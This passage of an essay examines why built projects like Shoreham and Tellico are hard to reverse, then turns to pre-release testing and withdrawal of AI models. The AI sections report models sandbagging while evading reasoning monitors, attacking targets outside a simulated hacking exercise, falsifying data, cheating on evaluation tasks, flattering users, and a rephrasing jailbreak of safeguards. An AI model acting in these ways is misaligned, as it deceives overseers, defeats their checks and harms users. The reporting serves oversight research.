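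The obstacle was a requirement that did not exist when construction began. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, began to require emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles of a plant. The requirement also applied to plants already under construction. These plans normally relied on local police and state officials.

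In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and that the county would not take part in any emergency plan. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to reach the mainland by road. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county and withheld the state's cooperation.

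The company wrote its own evacuation plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. The NRC let it test the reactor at up to 5% of full power from 1985, but the dispute with the county over evacuation continued. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a company could seek a licence without local cooperation, and in 1988 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to help where local governments would not. The NRC approved a full-power licence in April 1989.

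Two months earlier, the company had agreed to transfer Shoreham to a state power authority for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. It had been paying interest for years on a plant that earned nothing. The state could offer higher rates because it regulated the company's prices, so customers ended up paying for much of a plant that had never supplied them.

County and state officials stopped Shoreham by delaying it until the owner preferred a settlement. They never persuaded the NRC to refuse it a license. The price increases compensated investors for sunk costs, which made closure acceptable to the people who could have kept fighting it.

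The company's supporters argued that closing Shoreham wasted a working plant and meant burning more fossil fuel. By then, the right decision depended on the electricity the plant could still produce, the cost of running it and the risk of an accident that people could not escape.

The low-power tests also made removal more expensive. They were equivalent to only about two days of operation at full power, but they left parts of the reactor radioactive, so workers could no longer dismantle it as they would an unused reactor. Opponents had objected to the tests partly for this reason. The dismantling finished in 1994 and cost about $186 million.

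### Tellico, stopped by a court and revived by Congress

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, started building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a biologist found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood. Later that year Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which bars federal agencies from wiping out a protected species or destroying its critical habitat.

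Opponents of the dam sued under the new law. The trial judge agreed that the reservoir would probably destroy the snail darter's only known habitat, but would not stop a project so close to completion. The Supreme Court ruled against the dam by six votes to three in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the fish against the dam, even though Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project.

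Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that the Act should not apply to a project that was finished or nearly finished. He also predicted that Congress would change the law, and it soon did. In late 1978 it set up a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from the Act.

The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt it. As with the half-built factory, its members left out the money already spent and compared the dam's benefits with the remaining costs, including the value of the farmland that the reservoir would flood. The dam was more than 90% complete, but even the remaining costs outweighed its benefits.

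Congress overrode the committee that September. Supporters of the dam added an exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed it, and the TVA closed the gates in November. The vote looks like a sunk-cost error, but local interests could also explain it. The dam's benefits went to a few districts whose representatives worked hard for it, while taxpayers across the country shared the cost.

Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the federal government took the fish off its list of protected species in 2022. The extinction the Court had tried to prevent did not happen, although nobody could have counted on that in 1979.

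Unlike NEPA, the Endangered Species Act limited what the agency could decide, and the court stopped the dam on that basis. But the Act could not prevent Congress, which had funded the dam, from changing the law to allow it.

### Licensing in stages

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear regulators tried to avoid such late conflicts by requiring a company to get a permit to build a reactor and then a separate licence to operate it. The Supreme Court examined this system in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electricians* (1961).

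The company wanted to build an experimental reactor, later named Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 a committee of safety advisers told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not yet enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The Commission granted the construction permit anyway, because it expected further research to answer the remaining questions before the reactor started. Several labour unions challenged the permit, and an appeals court agreed that the Commission had to make a firm finding of safety before construction.

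The Supreme Court reversed this by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Commission could start with a provisional finding, since it would have to make a full and independent one before the reactor could operate. The company knew that it could lose everything it had spent if the Commission refused the second licence. The Commission could not approve an unsafe reactor just to protect that investment.

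Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe the second decision would be independent. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, the momentum favors the company over the public. He thought the agency would also want to protect its own reputation, since "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'". Psychologists later studied both motives in experiments on escalation.

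The majority was arguing about what the law required and Douglas about how officials behave, so both could be right. Approving a project in stages can also be sensible when the design is new. If research during construction will answer the open questions, waiting for every answer delays the project for little benefit, as long as the agency really will refuse approval if the answers are bad.

The Commission licensed Fermi 1 for low-power operation in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The reactor closed for good in 1972. The accident does not prove Douglas right, because the Commission might have licensed the reactor even if it had ignored the money already spent on building it.

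Later cases show that approval at the second decision was not automatic. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois operate, because it lacked confidence in the quality of the construction. This was the first such refusal, but the board approved the plant later that year after further inspections and hearings. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, the NRC halted safety-related construction in 1982 over similar problems, and the owners eventually converted it to a coal-fired power station.

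Refusals at the second stage were rare, but that alone is not evidence of bias, because companies have a reason to fix problems before the second review and inspectors visit throughout construction. A fair test would compare reactors with similar faults at different stages of completion.

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction. Before start-up, the NRC then mainly checks whether the company has built what was approved. The combined licence answers Douglas's objection by moving the main decision earlier, when a refusal wastes little money. It also protects investors from a late refusal, so it suits well-understood designs better than experimental ones like Fermi 1.

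### Features to test

These histories suggest five features that could make it easier to refuse something already built. Derrybrien and Shoreham were included because someone stopped them, so they cannot prove that any of the five works. For example, outside authorities might be involved in nine out of ten projects that owners had to remove, but also in nine out of ten that survived, in which case their involvement would not explain the removals. Tellico and Fermi 1, which both went ahead, allow some comparison, but four cases are far too few to separate the effects of the five features.

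| Feature | Support | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the original approver decides | Shoreham, where the county and state held out against the NRC; Derrybrien, where an EU court forced the review | Congress had funded Tellico and overruled both the Supreme Court and the committee |
| A penalty that grows with delay | Derrybrien after 2019; Shoreham, through interest on its debts | The state paid Derrybrien's fines, and any valid decision would probably have ended them |
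| No operation by default | Shoreham; Tellico until Congress intervened | Derrybrien ran for about sixteen years and still closed; Fermi 1 had to wait for a licence and got one |
| A review that can end in refusal | Derrybrien; Tellico in 1978 and 1979 | The Atomic Energy Commission could have refused Fermi 1 and did not |
| Money set aside for removal | Shoreham, loosely, because the settlement let customers' bills cover the cost | No case here tests a fund created in advance |

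Derrybrien is weaker evidence than it first appears for giving the later decision to a separate institution. One objector complained that the council and the planning board had both dealt with the original applications. The refusal therefore came from an institution that had helped approve the project, though about two decades later and after being ordered to reconsider it. Similarly, the office that had approved the drug Makena later proposed withdrawing it. A new mandate or new staff may therefore matter as much as a new institution.

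A growing penalty works only if it falls on someone who can end the delay. Gort Windfarms could have applied at any time after Ireland created substitute consent, but the state had to pay the fine. A daily charge on the operator, starting when it misses the deadline for an assessment, would penalize the party able to act. It would need a safeguard against hurried approval, since accepting a poor study may be the easiest way to stop the charge. It would also have to pause while the reviewer had the file, because charging the operator for the reviewer's delay would be unfair.

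Stopping operation by default gives the owner a reason to finish the review quickly and keeps other people from coming to depend on the project in the meantime. Shoreham had no customers to disconnect, whereas the Dakota Access Pipeline carried more oil by the end of its review than at the start. But a harmless project also stands idle, and an opponent can defeat it by delay alone. At Shoreham, Suffolk County only had to wait and never had to prove to the NRC that evacuation was impossible.

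A review can end in refusal only if the law lets the reviewer refuse and the reviewer can defend that decision afterwards. At Derrybrien, the owner had to show exceptional circumstances, so the board could refuse without proving that closure was the best outcome overall. Placing this burden on the owner makes refusal easier, including when it does more harm than good.

Setting money aside in advance lets officials enforce a refusal without first having to find the funds, and it stops an owner from avoiding the bill by going bankrupt, although it doesn't reduce the total cost of removal to society. In March 2022 an ESB spokesman said it was too early to estimate the cost of dismantling the turbines, and did not answer when asked whether customers would pay for the failed project. In the United States, by contrast, federal law has since 1977 required coal companies to post a bond for restoring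 the land before they start a surface mine. If they fail to restore it, the regulator can use the money to do the work.

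## How much testing AI models get before release

Test results are most useful before release, when a developer can still hold back an AI model without taking it away from anyone. It is hard to tell how often results arrive by then, because critics use phrases like "released without safety testing" for very different situations.

### Four reasons for missing results

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 June, and on 2 June nobody can find any safety results for it. There are four possible explanations:

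1. Nobody tested it.
2. Testers started work but had not finished by 1 June.
3. Testers finished in May, but the developer has not published what they found.
4. The developer decided that the model was too similar to one it had already tested to need testing again.

If nobody has tested the model by its release, or the testers are still working, any later verdict will be about a model people already use, just as a retroactive permit covers a kitchen that is already built. If the testers finished in May, the developer could consider their results before the launch, but outsiders can't check its decision. If the model is a variant of one already tested, how much the earlier tests reveal about it depends on how similar the two models are.

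In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, a faster and cheaper variant of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. It had tested whether Luna could help a novice make a known biological weapon, but not whether Luna could help an expert design a new one. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it skipped the expert-level testing because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the novice-level tests. Because OpenAI published this reasoning, outsiders can assess it and disagree.

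### Three disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google did not say whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

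Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the missing results made him suspect that Google had not finished testing before the release and still hadn't. He said Google might instead have finished but be withholding the results until it released the model to all its users. Google called the model a "preview" at the time, though it was also making it widely available to American college students. It denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

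Google said it had finished the tests but hadn't published the results. A model card published after release can't confirm this unless it gives the date of each test, because a company that finished testing before release and one that finished afterward could publish the same card.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a system card existed or would appear, and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no testing. He said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked what tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

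Soon after the release, people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had investigated the problem and changed the model's instructions. The episode shows that a model can be called "tested" when it has been tested for only a few things. Tests for help with weapons or hacking would not necessarily reveal this behavior, so the episode doesn't show that Hendrycks was wrong.

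The third dispute concerned GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive variant of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI released both on 5 March 2026, but its system card covered only Thinking. Two AI safety researchers wrote that, as far as they knew, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They later added that OpenAI had handled earlier Pro versions the same way, and that Pro was probably the same underlying model using more computing power on each question.

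OpenAI had defended this practice when it released GPT-5. It called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not repeat most of the tests. It reran the biological tests because extra computing can raise scores and the ordinary version was already close to a danger threshold. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.5 system card that it tests Pro versions separately where the extra computing could materially affect the risks.

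The rule is reasonable, but OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether the company applied it. The two critics had become interested by accident when they ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary version and saw a surprisingly large improvement. They still thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro could contribute to a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters also covered it.

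Developers can also decide that a model is not advanced enough to need a report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests it had published.

### How long outside evaluators had

Some system cards and evaluators' reports state how long outsiders could test a model before its release. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect these statements for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. The table uses that collection for models up to GPT-5.5. The last two rows come from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

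Besides METR, the evaluators are the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks; and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The working days in the last column are approximate and do not account for public holidays.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version | 5 |
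| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access to an early version 7 days before release | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
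| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days, on a near-final version | 3 at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. None of the periods in the table is that long. GPT-5's may have come close, because METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before release. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether METR still had access after that.

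The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because their own staff may test a model for much longer than outsiders do, and the table doesn't count that time. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, says that 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which suggests that a modest update needs less.

The table also doesn't show whether access periods are getting longer or shorter, because the rows cover different evaluators and different tasks, such as testing a model's knowledge of biology and looking for deception.

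### What evaluators could not finish

Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, but Apollo indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop.

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a model released before its tests were finished. AISI set out to test whether other software could catch Astra misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. In the time it had, AISI completed four simpler tests, but not those in which the model carries out long tasks.

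The finished tests gave some cause for concern. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take about 4 minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether the model does so.

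AISI also had not settled whether Astra would attack outsiders. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often mentioned in its written reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI released the model.

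OpenAI filled part of the gap with its own tests of the model's ability to evade monitors. But in these cases the developer did not wait for an outside evaluator to finish.

Sometimes an evaluator gets no access at all. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a first for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). METR did test that model, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. METR also contributed a report on Mythos 5.2 in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

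### Why counting days can mislead

The table includes only periods that somebody disclosed. METR, for example, did not state how long it had to test GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies mostly publish the periods that make them look careful, typical access is shorter than the table suggests. But evaluators may mention their time limits mainly when they had too little time, which would mean typical access is longer than the table suggests.

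Automated tests can also check a lot in a few days. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo simulated a research task and checked whether the model falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra never falsified data in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm this would cause.

Those numbers are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside of tests. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about how well the model would behave. Running the same test more times would not have helped much, but with more time Apollo could have designed more realistic tests.

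Even an evaluator with the right version of the model can fail to get a clear answer. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another without safeguards. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

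METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI progress.

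Testing a later version of a model gives results that are more likely to apply to the one customers get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find. SecureBio partly avoided this trade-off with GPT-6.2 Astra by testing early versions first and then the release candidates, which it received on 6 November. It delivered its final report on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If that report had contained a serious surprise, OpenAI would have had one full working day to respond, unless SecureBio had warned it earlier.

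The best argument for short tests is that many releases are small updates. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. It mainly had to check whether the new model was only a modest improvement, and found that it was. Repeating the full evaluation for every update would waste effort that evaluators could spend on less familiar models.

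A developer that compares each model only with the one before could miss a large gain in capability that builds up over several small steps, and so never see a reason for a full evaluation. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes. Seven months later, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long, though METR did not trust that number. Also comparing each model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for the most serious risks, reduces this danger.

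### Releases that developers delayed or changed

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's abilities. This is the clearest example of a developer holding back a finished model. The company instead gave access to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Access came through Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders secure important software before attackers can exploit its flaws.

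The public waited about two months for a model of the same class, Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the model's safeguards cautiously to release it "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A wide safety margin can therefore partly substitute for more testing time, though users will have some harmless requests refused.

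Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement since then. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model that everyone can use with strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for a less restricted version. The April decision therefore changed who got the most dangerous abilities and when, but was not a permanent refusal. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for a small launch, since serving 150 organisations takes less computing capacity than serving the whole public, though nobody outside the company can tell how much that mattered.

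On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking.

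By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and would at first limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. It did not give the original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

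Part of the interruption resulted from an earlier accident. OpenAI had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after other AI agents broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. The August restrictions, by contrast, followed tests that OpenAI had run to look for dangerous abilities.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI changed the model itself and supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway, but the fix added a second layer of protection in case the filters failed.

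Delaying the release of an open-weight model is especially valuable because the developer can't recall it afterward. In 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing one for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Sam Altman said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas.

These developers added safeguards, restricted who could use a model or waited, but none abandoned a model because of a test. These steps cost little compared with demolishing a wind farm, so a developer seldom has to choose between refusing outright to release a model and doing nothing. Because the steps also let the developer recover what it spent on training, it is hard to tell whether it would ever give up a model that no safeguard could make safe.

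### Bad news that did not delay a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests showed that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told each model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. If a model tried this without being told to, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Such a model could appear safer in tests of dangerous abilities than it really is.

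OpenAI went ahead because Astra respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That argument depends on tests that Astra may have recognised as such. To reduce this problem, OpenAI had both models continue about 54,000 real tasks that its employees had earlier given to AI agents. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

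OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models behave well. The company can change this limit, just as managers can change the limits they set for themselves.

There is less evidence about results that arrive after a release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. By that date GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks. AISI may have told OpenAI much earlier, and OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, so the finding gave OpenAI little new reason to act.

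Other late work changed only the documentation. In the four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its behaviour tests and corrected health scores that were wrong because of a faulty setup. To find out whether late results can change a release, researchers would need cases in which a late test result was much worse than the developer had expected.

The public record may leave out both warnings that a developer overrode and warnings that led it to postpone a release. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A developer can also quietly postpone a model it has never announced.

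## What happens when a released AI model is withdrawn or changed

A developer can postpone an unannounced model without telling anyone, but users notice when a developer withdraws a model that is already on sale. Withdrawals therefore leave a better public record than postponements.

| What people lost | Dates | Trigger | Who decided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum's face recognition models | January 2021 settlement | Training on users' photos without proper consent | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The models, for good |
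| ChatGPT in Italy | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | A data leak, no age checks and doubts about the use of personal data | Italy's data protection authority | Four weeks without the service |
| An update to GPT-4o | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Flattery | OpenAI | Little, since the earlier version was ready |
| GPT-4o itself | August 2025, then 13 February 2026 | Newer models | OpenAI | Protests from attached users |
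| Grok in three Asian countries | From 10–15 January 2026 until about the end of the month | Sexual images made without consent | National regulators | Lost access, for those who did not evade the block |
| Claude Fable 5, worldwide | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | A way around its safeguards | US Department of Commerce | Nearly three weeks without the model, then more refusals |

### The update that flattered people

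In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behaviour to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

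OpenAI's launch checks did not test whether the model flattered users. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI sided with the users, but the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered.

The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Removing the update was easy because a replacement already existed and nobody had had time to build much around a version less than a week old, but it didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

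OpenAI reversed its own recent decision here, which the experiments on escalation suggest people are reluctant to do. But it had little to lose by admitting the mistake, and users were complaining. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### The model that came back

Removing GPT-4o entirely went less smoothly. OpenAI dropped it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got it back. Some wanted time to move their work to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that others had grown attached to it.

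GPT-4o had been available for over a year by then, long enough for people to form habits, while the April update had lasted only days. Because the two cases involve the same company and nearly the same product, they suggest that a model gets harder to remove the longer it has been available. GPT-5's different manner may also explain some of the anger.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), though that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people on a service of ChatGPT's size. In the months before, the company had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more of the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who still tried to build their own versions before the old one disappeared. Software developers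 could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it had newer products, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company would withdraw a dangerous model against its users' wishes. It does show that users can make a company restore a withdrawn model within a day.

### Regulators who blocked a chatbot

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to act against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy. A fault had recently exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and objected that nothing kept young children from using the service.

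ChatGPT returned four weeks later. OpenAI had published clearer privacy information, added an age check and given people a form to object to the use of their data in training. It did not have to retrain the model, so whatever the model had learned from Italians' data stayed in it. The regulator secured the changes that were easy to make afterwards, as with under-enforcement in English planning.

Governments acted faster and more widely against Grok's image tool. In January 2026, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children without consent, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block it, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that the authorities said they would restore access once xAI and the social network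 X obeyed local law and had stronger safeguards.

APSN (2026) reports that Indonesia restored access to Grok after X gave it written commitments. A ministry official called these commitments "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry said it would block Grok again if it found violations, according to Marketing-Interactive. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator also promised to watch the service closely.

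These regulators could act quickly partly because a block mostly harmed others. None of them had approved Grok or invested in it, and residents could use other chatbots. But the blocks were less effective than they appeared. Indonesia and Malaysia told internet providers to stop looking up the service's address, and eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* explains that users could get around this with a different address-lookup service or a virtual private network. The blocks also couldn't retrieve images that people had already copied.

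### Three weeks without Fable 5

The largest withdrawal so far began three days after Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. After the release, Amazon researchers found that they could rephrase requests to get the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The finding reached the US government, which issued its export control order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic cut off all customers because it could not check their nationality in real time. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59pm (Willison, 2026).

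Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, before the model returned. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model worse at coding and unwilling to answer basic biology questions.

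The security benefit of the suspension is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It also reported that government researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the order took a useful model away from customers for little gain in security. But this account comes from the company whose product was suspended, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

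In this case, a result that arrived after release led to a suspension. Anthropic had already tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and private testers, so the Amazon finding added to a long review rather than supplying a missing one. The suspension went ahead despite Anthropic's objections because someone outside the company had the power to order it and did not bear the commercial loss.

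The order also affected models that had not yet been released. Fortune (2026) predicted that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Anthropic offered the government more access to future models and their safeguards before release. So a dispute over a released model led to earlier review of later ones, when a refusal would cost less.

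### Orders to delete a model

The nearest equivalent to demolition is an order to destroy a model. The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, has obtained several such orders since 2019 against companies that built algorithms with improperly collected data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it misled users about whether face recognition was on, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop technology it sold to businesses. The settlement required the company to delete the models as well as the data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its face recognition algorithms and to stop using the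 technology for security for five years.

Such an order takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules, so a company that expects one has less reason to break them.

All three companies settled, though, and their models were much smaller than a frontier model. Everalbum had already closed its app and said that its newer technology did not use the photos. A frontier model costs far more to develop, and unlawful data may make up only a small share of its training data. Its developer would fight deletion harder, and deleting it would waste more useful work. A regulator might therefore accept a filter or retraining without the data, as the judges in India accepted payment and repair.

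### Money spent before anyone decides

A finished but unreleased model is like a factory that has been built but not opened. Even when a model is evaluated before release, its developer has already spent the money to train it, so a careful reviewer should accept more risk than they would have before training began.

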